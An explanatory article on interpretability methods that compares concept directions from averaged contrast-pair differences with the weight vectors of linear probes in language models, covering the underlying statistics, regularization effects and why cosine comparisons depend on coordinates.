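# Comparing concept directions with linear probe weights in language models

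## Representations, contrast pairs and linear probes

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and computes its predictions from them. Researchers often describe a concept inside such a model, such as gender or the language of a text, as a direction among these vectors, and they have two common ways of finding one. For gender, both can start from word pairs such as "king" and "queen", "actor" and "actress", and "man" and "woman". A researcher can subtract the model's vector for the male word from its vector for the female word in each pair, then average the differences. She can also train a simple classifier to tell the female words from the male ones and use its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the entries of a word's vector, as a second vector of the same length. Either vector could be called the model's gender direction. Under certain mathematical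 conditions, the two must point the same way. Researchers have to measure whether real models meet those conditions, and the results so far range from a close match between the two directions to almost none.

### From text to vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step processes each vector separately, and both add their output to the existing vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls this running total the "residual stream"; other authors use "activations", "hidden states" or "embeddings". "Representation" covers all of these terms and means the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

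The Llama-style model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A ten-token sentence therefore has 320 representations, not counting the initial embeddings. Researchers often use the last token because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole input.

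The last position is also where the model makes its prediction. For every token in its vocabulary the model holds one more vector, the unembedding vector. It takes the dot product of the final layer's representation with each unembedding vector (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up), which gives every token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out. With h for the final representation of the text x, and u(y) for the unembedding vector of token y:

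P(y | x) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The exponential makes all scores positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, go through a consequence that matters for everything built on this formula. If one divides the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the sum at the bottom cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves

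log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = h · (u("queen") − u("king")).

So at the final layer, the difference between two unembedding vectors already acts as a small classifier. Its dot product with the representation of a text measures how strongly the model favors, for example, "queen" over "king" as the next word. Lee and colleagues stress that the formula applies only to the final layer and guarantees nothing about earlier layers.

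Representations and unembedding vectors are easy to confuse. The model computes a representation of a text, such as "She is the monarch of England", each time it processes that text. Each possible next token, such as "queen", has an unembedding vector that stays fixed after training. Subtracting one vector from another within either set can give a gender direction, but the two directions need not be the same.

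### Subtracting and averaging

A contrast pair is two inputs that are meant to differ in only one concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call these counterfactual pairs. They define a concept as any factor that can change in isolation. For example, a text can switch from French to English and keep its meaning. They also fix an order, such as male to female, so that the sign of the resulting vector indicates the direction of the change.

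Subtracting one representation in the pair from the other gives a difference vector. Suppose a model used only two numbers per word, with "king" at (2, 1), "queen" at (3, 5), "actor" at (0, 2) and "actress" at (2, 5). Subtracting the male word from the female word gives (1, 4) for the royal pair and (2, 3) for the stage pair, and the average of these vectors is (1.5, 3.5). Subtracting the average of the male words, (1, 1.5), from the average of the female words, (2.5, 5), gives the same result. The two methods agree for any set of complete pairs, so the name "mean difference" fits both. The second method also works without pairs, using one set of texts that show the concept and another set that do not.

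Vector differences are averaged over many pairs because no real pair differs in only one respect. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, point out that Queen is also a band, so "queen" appears in contexts where "king" never does, and the difference between the two vectors reflects rock music as well as gender. Averaging tends to cancel such incidental differences, but it will not cancel one that recurs in most of the pairs, however many are collected.

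### Training the classifier

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes representations as its input, and most of the work compared in this field uses logistic regression. For a representation h the probe computes a score

s = w · h + b,

where w is a vector of weights and b a single number, the offset. It converts the score into a probability that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

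A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 about 0.12. Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for "queen" and 0 for "king". Training looks for the w and b that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the right answer is 1, the loss rises from about 0.1 when the probe gives that answer a probability of 0.9 to about 2.3 when it gives a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

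The loss normally includes one more term, λ‖w‖², which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Without it, once some w and b classify every training example correctly, each doubling of both lowers the loss further, so there is no best solution. This happens very often with probes on language models, because a few dozen words in a space of 4,096 dimensions can nearly always be separated by a flat boundary, and usually by a great many. The penalty stops the weights from growing indefinitely and determines which of these boundaries the probe learns. Scikit-learn's `sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression`, a widely used Python implementation, applies the penalty by default.

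A probe's direction is its weight vector, w. The offset b only shifts the threshold. Moving a representation along w raises the score more than moving it the same distance in any other direction.

The mean difference depends on nothing but the two class averages. The probe weights depend on where all the training examples lie, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why a probe can separate two classes better than the line between their averages does. The same flexibility has a cost. Park and colleagues imagine training texts in which the French ones are disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then pick up maleness as a useful clue and build it into its weights. Their own direction, which comes from differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words, would leave it out. (A mean difference over unpaired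 French and English texts would have no such protection, since the average French text would also be more male.)

### Cosine similarity

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It lies between −1 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is exactly 1, because the second vector is twice the first. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, because the vectors are perpendicular. Cosine similarity ignores length, which makes it suitable for probes because the length of a probe's weight vector depends on the regularization penalty.

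Intermediate cosine similarities are easy to misread because intuitions from two dimensions fail in high dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0. A value of 0.3 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the directions are still far from aligned. These angles assume the standard inner product. Park and colleagues propose replacing it with a causal inner product, which makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently.

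### What "linear representation" means

The idea behind both methods goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that made the term popular, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Park and colleagues noticed that people meant at least three things by it:

- The pairs share a direction. "Queen" minus "king" is roughly parallel to "woman" minus "man", and so on for every pair that differs in gender.
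- A linear probe can read the concept. The probability that the output will be in French, for example, follows from a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.
- Adding a vector changes the concept. Someone adds an English-to-French vector to the representation while the model runs, and the output switches to French with everything else left alone. This is steering.

One direction may not do all three jobs. Comparing the mean difference with probe weights tests one of the links, whether the direction the pairs share is also the one a probe uses to read the concept. Lee and colleagues show where the gap between these two lies. In the formal treatment by Park and colleagues, the reading direction comes directly from the unembedding vectors of the pairs. An ordinary probe learns both w and b from labelled examples, so it might find the direction that the pairs share or another one that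 happens to separate the data. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, proposed a theory that the shared direction and the probe weights should correspond, and checked it on 27 word concepts.

Even a perfect match between a concept direction and probe weights would not settle the steering claim. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (whether a linear function can decode the concept from it) from its use (whether the model's later computation depends on it). Probes provide evidence about formation, but testing use requires intervening on the representation and observing the output.

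Their larger complaint is that most papers rely on a weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear directions, which no counterexample can refute. The strong form, that all features are linear directions, does have counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the definition of the concept alone can matter. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone, and the probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A cosine similarity for "the gender direction" calls for the same caution, because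 the model may not represent gender in the single words "king" and "queen" and gender in a sentence about a nurse as the same concept.

### From word analogies to behaviour probes

The idea that concepts are directions predates today's language models. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, examined word vectors from a recurrent network, an earlier kind of language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The step from plural to singular was roughly constant, with "apple" minus "apples" close to "car" minus "cars". The same was true of gender, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector very close to "queen". They tested this with questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", computing b − a + c and answering with the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. Their best vectors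 answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing.

Scores rose quickly after that, and then a harder test appeared. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy questions but below 30% on a larger collection, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced this set of 99,200 questions on 40 relations in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. For a cleaner comparison, the GloVe vectors they trained themselves scored 80.4% on the older Google test and 28.5% on the new one. The older test had overstated the method's accuracy because more than half of its questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals, a relation that works well. Gender did not do especially well on the new test. With word vectors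 that Gladkova and colleagues built from co-occurrence counts, accuracy on pairs like "actor" and "actress" never exceeded 25% at any window size they tried.

The scoring was also generous, because by convention the three words in the question do not count as answers. Drozd and colleagues cite a finding by Tal Linzen that accuracy drops to zero without this rule, which means that the word nearest to the sum was usually one of those three. There may still have been a shared direction, but the famous equation was weaker evidence for it than it seemed.

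Drozd and colleagues also came close to the modern comparison. On the same word pairs, they tested an averaged offset, which is a mean difference, and a method that multiplied the output of a logistic regression by a similarity score. For word-formation relations such as "bake" and "baker", the averaged offset reached 15.2% accuracy with Skip-Gram vectors and the classifier method reached 45.6%. For encyclopedic relations with GloVe vectors, the averaged offset did better, with 44.8% against 40.6%. They wanted better answers to analogy questions, so they compared accuracies rather than directions. Still, the results were an early hint that averaging and classifying can draw different information from the same vectors.

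Interest in the hypothesis has since grown quickly. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers using the term in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The concepts studied have also shifted, from word pairs to safety-relevant behaviours. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes the mean difference between two behavioural conditions and trains a logistic regression on the same representations to check how well the conditions separate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five probe directions for each of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, and treats a cosine similarity near 1 as a sign that two methods have found the same direction.

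Mean difference and logistic regression do not always find the same direction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) applies both to a model's handling of the instruction hierarchy, the ranking that decides which instruction should win when two conflict. Both methods separated the two classes cleanly, but the absolute cosine similarity between their directions, averaged over layers, was only 0.069.

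## When class means and classifier weights give the same direction

Two directions that separate the same classes can be almost perpendicular even when nothing unusual is happening in the language model. Elementary statistics predicts this when the examples vary much more in some directions than in others. It also predicts that the two directions can have a cosine of 0.99 when the labels are assigned by coin flip. Either result is hard to interpret without knowing how the data vary, how many examples there were and how strong the penalty on the classifier's weights was.

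### The best weights for two Gaussian classes

Suppose the representations that have the concept form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around an average m₁, those without it form another around m₀, and both clouds have the same shape and orientation. The mean difference is d = m₁ − m₀. The covariance matrix S describes the shape of the clouds. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry of the representation, and its other cells record how far pairs of entries rise and fall together. At a point h, the density of a cloud with average m is proportional to

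exp(−½ (h − m) · S⁻¹(h − m)).

Dividing one cloud's density by the other's and taking the logarithm gives the log odds that h has the concept, up to a constant. The term h · S⁻¹h appears in both clouds and cancels, which leaves

log [P(concept | h) / P(no concept | h)] = (S⁻¹d) · h + constant.

A logistic regression probe has exactly this form, a weighted sum plus an offset. With unlimited examples and no penalty it therefore learns, up to the offset,

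w = S⁻¹d.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove the same result in a different way in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements. They stretch and squeeze the space until both clouds are round, so that the best direction is the line between the two centers, and then undo the stretching. The formula goes back to Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936.

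Multiplying by S⁻¹ divides by the variance. The same gap between the classes is stronger evidence in a direction where the examples vary less, so the probe gives it more weight there. The mean difference ignores the variance, so the two directions agree only if S⁻¹ leaves the direction of d unchanged. This happens when the clouds are spherical, with the same variance σ² in every direction, because then w = d/σ². More generally, it happens when d is an eigenvector of S, a direction that S stretches without turning. If Sd = vd for some number v, then S⁻¹d = d/v, and w is again a multiple of d. For every other d, the directions differ even with unlimited examples.

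If d = (1, 1) and S has variances 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the weights are (1, 1/9). Their dot product with d is 10/9, and the two lengths are about 1.006 and 1.414, so the cosine similarity is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. The classes differ by the same amount in both entries, but the second entry is much noisier, so the probe gives it one-ninth the weight. With equally common classes, a threshold along w classifies 70% of new examples correctly, compared with 62% for a threshold along d.

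The cosine can fall further. How far depends on the condition number k, the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. Call these two variances V and v. Every eigenvector of S has a variance s between them, so (s − v)(V − s) cannot be negative, which rearranges to

(v + V)s ≥ s² + vV.

Multiplying this by the squared component of w along each eigenvector and adding up, with d = Sw, gives

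(v + V)(w · d) ≥ ‖d‖² + vV‖w‖² ≥ 2√(vV) ‖d‖‖w‖,

where the last step holds because a square is never negative. Dividing by the two lengths and by v + V yields the bound

cosine similarity ≥ 2√k / (1 + k).

At k = 9 the lowest possible value is 0.6, and d = (1, 3) reaches it in the example above, with weights of (1, 1/3). At k = 10,000 the lowest value is about 0.02. A condition number of about 840 would already permit the average of 0.069 that *How Language Models Choose Sides* reported. (The cosine can never turn negative in this setting, so a negative value points to finite samples or to classes with different shapes.)

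Even in the worst case, where the cosine is lowest, both directions still help separate the classes. With variances 1 and 10,000, this case occurs at d = (1, 100). The classes are then one standard deviation apart in each entry, so each entry separates them equally well on its own. Yet the mean difference lies within a degree of the high-variance axis, and the weights, (1, 0.01), lie within a degree of the low-variance axis. The cosine can therefore be low even when the model encodes the concept clearly.

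### Turning away from a nuisance feature

In the examples so far, the variance differs from axis to axis. In real representations, the two directions more often differ because other features overlap with the concept. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a hypothetical truth direction, along which a statement's representation moves if the statement is true. A second feature varies independently of truth, but its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Because this feature is equally common among true and false statements, it shifts both class averages by the same amount and cancels out of the mean difference. It still moves individual statements along the truth direction, which makes the classes harder to separate. A probe can correct for this by tilting its weights away from the second feature until that feature barely changes the score, which removes much of the noise and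 only a little of the signal.

Neuroscientists met the same problem with brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two measurement channels. The first picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), and the channel with no signal gets a weight of the same size as the channel with all of it. A surgeon who used these weights to locate brain function could operate in the wrong place. The class means differ only in the first channel, so the mean difference is a multiple of (1, 0), at 45 degrees to the weights.

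The two directions differ more in their second example. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated (variances 1.02 and 0.15, covariance −0.30). The formula S⁻¹d gives weights proportional to (1, 2), so the second channel gets twice the weight of the first even though it carries no information about the class on its own. The cosine with d is 0.45, close to 0.43, the lowest value this covariance allows. These weights improve the probe, whose score correlates with the class label at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone.

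Haufe and colleagues call the weights a "filter" and the direction in which the signal shows up in the data a "pattern". Since w = S⁻¹d, multiplying the filter by S gives the pattern, Sw = d. In the second example, S times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which removes the misleading weight on the second channel. Their general theorem uses the covariance of all the data, with the classes pooled, and divides by the variance of the score. These differences change only the length of the result. If a share p of the examples has the concept, the overall covariance is S + p(1 − p)ddᵀ, and the extra term only adds a multiple of d when multiplied by w.

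For a single concept, the two directions coincide exactly when d is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Their paper states that filters are proportional to patterns only if the channels are uncorrelated, but for a single concept this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the overall covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, the channels are uncorrelated, yet the weights (1, 1) give the pattern (1, 9). With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the channels are correlated, but the directions coincide for d = (1, 1) because it is an eigenvector.

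To measure the effect with more channels and limited data, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, on 64 channels arranged in a square grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor that overlapped with it in one corner made up 60%, and noise made up the remaining 30%. They then correlated each method's vector with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for unpenalized weights and 0.76 for weights with a penalty on their squared length. After conversion to patterns, it was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all the classifiers. It was also in that range for the covariance of each channel with the class label, which is proportional to the mean difference. The weight vectors also had large values in a corner of the grid that held only the distractor, and this was consistent enough across repetitions that the corner would have been significant in a statistical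 test.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, extended the argument to image classifiers, where concept directions are called "concept activation vectors" and are usually the weights of a linear classifier. They proved that for a yes-or-no concept the pattern is exactly the difference between the class averages. They then planted concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and took as the true direction the representation of an image with the concept minus that of the same image without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the mean difference was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine (a linear classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between the classes), although the weights separated the classes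 better. The comparison favors the mean difference, because the reference is itself a set of difference vectors, but the results match what S⁻¹d predicts.

The choice between the mean difference and probe weights can change a conclusion about what a network uses. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional classifier with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves inputs along (1, 1), so the concept cannot affect the output. They measured the classifier's sensitivity to the concept as the dot product of its weights with the estimated concept direction. The sensitivity was correctly zero when they used the mean difference, but with probe weights it depended on the angle of an irrelevant source of noise.

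### Agreement by construction

So far a mismatch has been the danger. A match can be just as uninformative, and the reason lies in how logistic regression is trained. Where the average loss plus λ‖w‖² is smallest, its slope with respect to every parameter is zero. For n examples with representations hᵢ, labels yᵢ and predicted probabilities pᵢ, setting the slope with respect to w to zero gives

w = (1 / 2λn) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ.

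Software usually leaves the offset b out of the penalty. Setting the slope with respect to b to zero then gives

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

For an example with the concept, yᵢ − pᵢ is 1 − pᵢ, and for one without it, −pᵢ. Either way its size is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong answer. According to the second equation, these error probabilities add up to the same total in both classes. Dividing by that total turns the first equation into a weighted average of the examples with the concept minus a weighted average of those without it, times a positive constant. The probe's direction is therefore always a difference of class means, only not of the plain ones. An example to which the probe gives a 0.5 chance of the wrong answer counts ten times as much as one with a chance of 0.05. The identity is exact for any dataset, Gaussian or not. (If the software penalizes the offset too, or the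 probe has none, the totals need not match, and the weights can pick up part of the average representation of the whole dataset.)

Carmichael and Marron (2017) derive the corresponding result for support vector machines (SVMs) in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*. An SVM's weight vector also always points from a weighted average of one class to a weighted average of the other, but examples beyond the margin are left out of both averages.

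The more unequal the error probabilities are, the further the probe direction can be from the mean difference d. A strong penalty makes these probabilities nearly equal within each class. As λ grows, w shrinks towards zero, and the probe gives nearly the same probability to every example. For balanced classes, that probability is one half, every example counts equally, and w approaches d/(8λ). For unbalanced classes, it is the share of examples with the concept. Examples within each class still count equally, so the direction of w still approaches that of d as long as the offset is free.

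For Gaussian classes and unlimited data one can follow the whole path. Penalized logistic regression then has the direction

(S + τI)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is 2λ divided by the average of p(1 − p) over the data. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix in this way is a standard repair for covariance estimates from too few examples. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), which analyzes classifiers of this kind, calls it "merely a heuristic" in classification. Here its effect is easy to see. In the example with d = (1, 1) and variances 1 and 9, the cosine with d is 0.78 without a penalty, 0.83 at τ = 1, 0.97 at τ = 10 and 0.999 at τ = 100. The data have not changed at all.

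Carmichael and Marron show that when a support vector machine is trained on balanced classes, with a strong enough penalty relative to the spread of the data, its weights point exactly along the difference between the class means. With unbalanced classes, the weights come close to that direction. In one of their examples, with 21 points in one class and 20 in the other, a strongly penalized machine assigned every point to the larger class, although its direction stayed near the mean difference. The errors came from its offset, so low accuracy doesn't show that the penalty has left the direction unchanged.

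A highly accurate probe may still have been trained with a strong penalty. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier result that, for two balanced Gaussian classes, the best penalty for support vector and least-squares classifiers was infinitely strong, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. A researcher who tunes the penalty for accuracy may therefore unintentionally move the probe towards the difference between the class means.

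### Few examples, many dimensions

The most extreme case is a single contrast pair. The probe's direction is a weighted average of the examples, so with only one example it is exactly the difference vector, whatever the penalty. Similarly, the widest-margin boundary between "king" and "queen" lies halfway between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. The cosine between the probe's direction and the difference vector is therefore 1 for any two words.

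With more pairs, the agreement is no longer perfect but stays close in high dimensions. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, study Gaussian classes with more dimensions than examples. Once the dimensions outnumber the examples by more than two, a linear function can almost always reproduce every training label exactly. Gradient descent on an unpenalized logistic regression then converges to the direction with the widest margin. If there are enough dimensions and no single direction dominates the variance, every training example lies exactly on the margin. Under stricter conditions, this holds even when a fixed share of the labels is randomly flipped.

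Labels that are random throughout make the consequence for cosine similarity plain. Let X be a table with one example per row, n rows and D columns filled with independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let y list balanced labels coded as +1 and −1. The offset hardly matters here and can be left out. The shortest weight vector that reproduces all the labels, which is also the widest-margin direction once every example lies on the margin, is

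w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

and the mean difference is

d = (2/n) Xᵀy.

Write K for XXᵀ, the table of dot products between examples. The cosine similarity works out as

n / √[(y · Ky)(y · K⁻¹y)].

For large D the first factor under the root is close to nD and the second close to n/(D − n), so

cosine similarity ≈ √(1 − n/D).

With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the vector that fits all the labels has a cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference, even though there is no concept to find. With 1,000 examples, the cosine is still about 0.87.

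The weighted-means identity explains why the two directions agree. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so fitting one example does almost nothing to fit the others, and no example is much harder to fit than the rest. Each example must therefore contribute separately to the probe's weight vector, and examples in the same class get almost equal weights, which leaves the plain difference between the class means.

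Real representations do not spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions, which weakens the effect. Wang and Thrampoulidis's proof that every example lies on the margin assumes, among other conditions, that the largest variance multiplied by the number of examples is less than the sum of all the other variances. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the data behave as if they had far fewer dimensions. It is hard to predict how many fewer, so the built-in agreement has to be measured on the data being studied.

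### Choices that decide the result

A split-half test computes the two vectors on separate data to remove the agreement that comes from using the same examples. With random labels, a mean difference from one half and a probe from the other are unrelated, so their cosine stays close to zero. Both members of a pair should go into the same half. If "king" and "queen" are in different halves, whatever the two words share enters the two directions with opposite signs and lowers the cosine.

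Splitting the data makes each estimate noisier because each half has fewer examples. Suppose again that the clouds are spherical with variance 1 in 4,096 dimensions, so that the true cosine is 1, and that each half has 50 examples per class. The noise in each mean difference then has a squared length of about 4 × 4,096/100, or 164. If the true class averages are 12.8 apart, the squared length of the real difference is also 164, and mean differences from separate halves have a cosine of only about 0.5. The ideal classifier would make practically no mistakes at that distance. The cosine between a probe trained on one half and the mean difference from the other is no higher. So noise can lower a split-half cosine to 0.5 even when the true directions are identical, while a probe and a mean difference both computed from all the data would have a cosine of nearly 1.

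A researcher can estimate the noise by also comparing each method with itself across the halves. To correct for the noise, the researcher divides the cosine between the mean difference and the probe by the square root of the product of these two self-comparisons. In the example, this gives 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The correction becomes unstable when the self-comparisons are close to zero. Using more examples reduces the noise itself, as does using pairs that differ in little besides the concept.

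To expose agreement by construction, the researcher has to compute both vectors in the permuted-label baseline from the same shuffled labels. If she shuffles the labels for the probe but keeps the real ones for the mean difference, the baseline cosine will usually be small, and almost any result will look impressive beside it. In the Gaussian example with 100 examples, the correct baseline would be 0.99, so an observed cosine of 0.99 would not be evidence of anything beyond agreement by construction.

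Scaling affects the cosine as much as sampling does. Pahde and colleagues point out that multiplying one entry of every representation by a factor γ multiplies that entry of the mean difference by γ but divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalized probe by γ. The probe's predictions stay the same because the product of the entry and its weight doesn't change. If the mean difference and the weights are both (1, 1), tripling the second entry of every representation changes them to (1, 3) and (1, 1/3), and their cosine drops from 1 to 0.6. Many researchers standardize the entries before they train a probe, dividing each by its standard deviation. In the example with variances 1 and 9, dividing by the standard deviations within each class turns both d and w into (1, 1/3) and raises the cosine from 0.78 to 1. Standardizing for the probe but taking the mean difference from the raw representations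 gives 0.89. The data and the classifier are the same in all three cases. Standardizing also doesn't remove correlations between entries. If two entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the classes differ only in the first, the cosine is still only 0.74.

The strength of the penalty also depends on scale. If all representations become ten times longer, the probe needs weights only a tenth as large to give the same scores, so the same λ gives a penalty a hundredth as large. If representations grow longer from layer to layer, a fixed λ would penalize the probe heavily in early layers and hardly at all in late ones. The cosine could then fall with depth even if the model encoded the concept in the same way throughout. In scikit-learn, a smaller C means a stronger penalty, and at the default C the penalty also weakens relative to the average loss as the number of examples grows.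 Repeating the comparison over several orders of magnitude of C takes little compute and shows whether a match depends on the penalty.

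## Why the comparison depends on how angles are measured

Tripling one entry of every representation lowered the cosine in the earlier example from 1 to 0.6, although the probe's predictions stayed the same. Other changes of coordinates can also alter the cosine without altering the predictions, because difference vectors and probe weights change in opposite ways. Interpreting the cosine therefore requires a reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another.

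### Two transformation laws

Suppose a researcher replaces every representation h with h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. The difference between two representations becomes Ah₁ − Ah₀ = A(h₁ − h₀), so a difference vector v turns into

v′ = Av.

A mean difference is an average of difference vectors and follows the same rule. Probe weights exist to give each input a score. For new weights w′ to give the old scores, w′ · Ah has to equal w · h for every h, which requires

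w′ = A⁻ᵀw,

where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. (Adding a constant vector to every representation affects neither v nor w. It cancels out of the differences, and the probe's offset absorbs it.)

Suppose A = diag(1, 10), which multiplies the second entry by 10, and v and w are both (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 and their cosine is 1. After the change, v′ is (1, 10) and w′ is (1, 0.1). The dot product is still 1 + 1 = 2, but the lengths are now about 10.05 and 1.005, so the cosine falls to 2/10.1, or about 0.20, and the angle between the vectors grows from 0 to about 79 degrees.

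The dot product stays the same because it measures how much the probe's score changes when a representation moves by v, which doesn't depend on coordinates. The cosine also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which do depend on coordinates. Cosines between two difference vectors can change as well. For example, the same A turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, 10) and (1, −10), which are almost opposite. But two difference vectors that point the same way will do so in any coordinates, whereas a difference vector and probe weights that point the same way in one coordinate system may not in another.

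At the final layer, the model's predictions don't determine a unique set of coordinates. Park and colleagues point out that the softmax depends on the representations h and unembedding vectors u(y) only through their dot products h · u(y). If every h becomes Ah and every u(y) becomes A⁻ᵀu(y), the dot products and next-token probabilities stay the same. Two models with identical predictions could therefore give cosines of 1 and 0.20 for the same concept. A Llama model could be changed this way without a new architecture, because it multiplies each entry of the last vector by a learned gain just before the unembedding step. One could multiply a single gain by 10 and divide the matching entry of every unembedding vector by 10.

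By the same argument, the unembedding difference u("queen") − u("king") transforms like probe weights, becoming A⁻ᵀ(u("queen") − u("king")), even though it comes from a subtraction.

### Why weights alone do not determine a difference

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use these laws to criticize common practice. Software stores both kinds of vector as lists of numbers of the same length, and researchers routinely compare them by cosine or add either kind to a model's representations. Yao and colleagues ask whether any general rule f could convert weights w into a difference vector. The rule would have to give consistent answers in all coordinate systems, meaning that f(A⁻ᵀw) = Af(w) for every invertible A. They prove that in two or more dimensions, the only such rule sends every w to the zero vector.

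The two-dimensional case shows why. Let w be (1, 0), so that the score is the first entry, and let f(w) be (p, q). Doubling the second entry of every representation leaves the scores and therefore the weights unchanged, so f(w) must also stay the same. But the doubling turns (p, q) into (p, 2q), so q must be 0. Adding the first entry to the second also leaves the weights unchanged but turns (p, q) into (p, q + p), so p must be 0 too. The weights determine how much each movement raises the score, but many movements raise it equally, and the weights don't determine which of them to choose.

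An inner product defines which vectors are perpendicular and which are equally long, so it gives a researcher a reason to choose the movement that raises the score most per unit of distance. Yao and colleagues show that the resulting match between weights and differences still holds after rotations and reflections, because A⁻ᵀ equals A for these changes and both sets of vectors transform the same way. If only directions matter, the match also holds after uniform scaling. They therefore accept a cosine between a probe and a steering vector as meaningful if rotations and uniform scalings are the only changes that leave the representation essentially the same.

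The penalty in probe training, however, acts on the ordinary squared length of w, so a penalized probe follows the law for weights only under rotations and reflections, as Yao and colleagues note. As the previous section showed, a very strong penalty brings the probe's direction close to the mean difference, so the probe follows the law for differences instead. Its cosine with the mean difference would be near 1 both before and after the stretch by diag(1, 10), but this stability would come from the penalty and would not be evidence about the model.

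### Which coordinates the architecture leaves open

How much this weakens a real comparison depends on where in the network the comparison is made. Yao and colleagues propose checking whether a reported number changes when someone changes a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. If it does, the number describes the parameters and not the function.

Cosines inside an attention head can change without affecting how the head distributes attention. The head computes a query vector for one token and a key vector for another, and their dot product determines how much attention the first token pays to the second. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose preserves every dot product but can change the angles between keys. Many models, including Llama, encode token positions by rotating pairs of entries in the queries and keys, which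 restricts the permitted matrices. Scaling each pair in the keys by its own factor, and the same pair in the queries by the inverse of that factor, is still permitted and can change the angles.

KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses the cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones to discard. Yao and colleagues point out that it could therefore discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other. This distance stays the same under any permitted change of coordinates.

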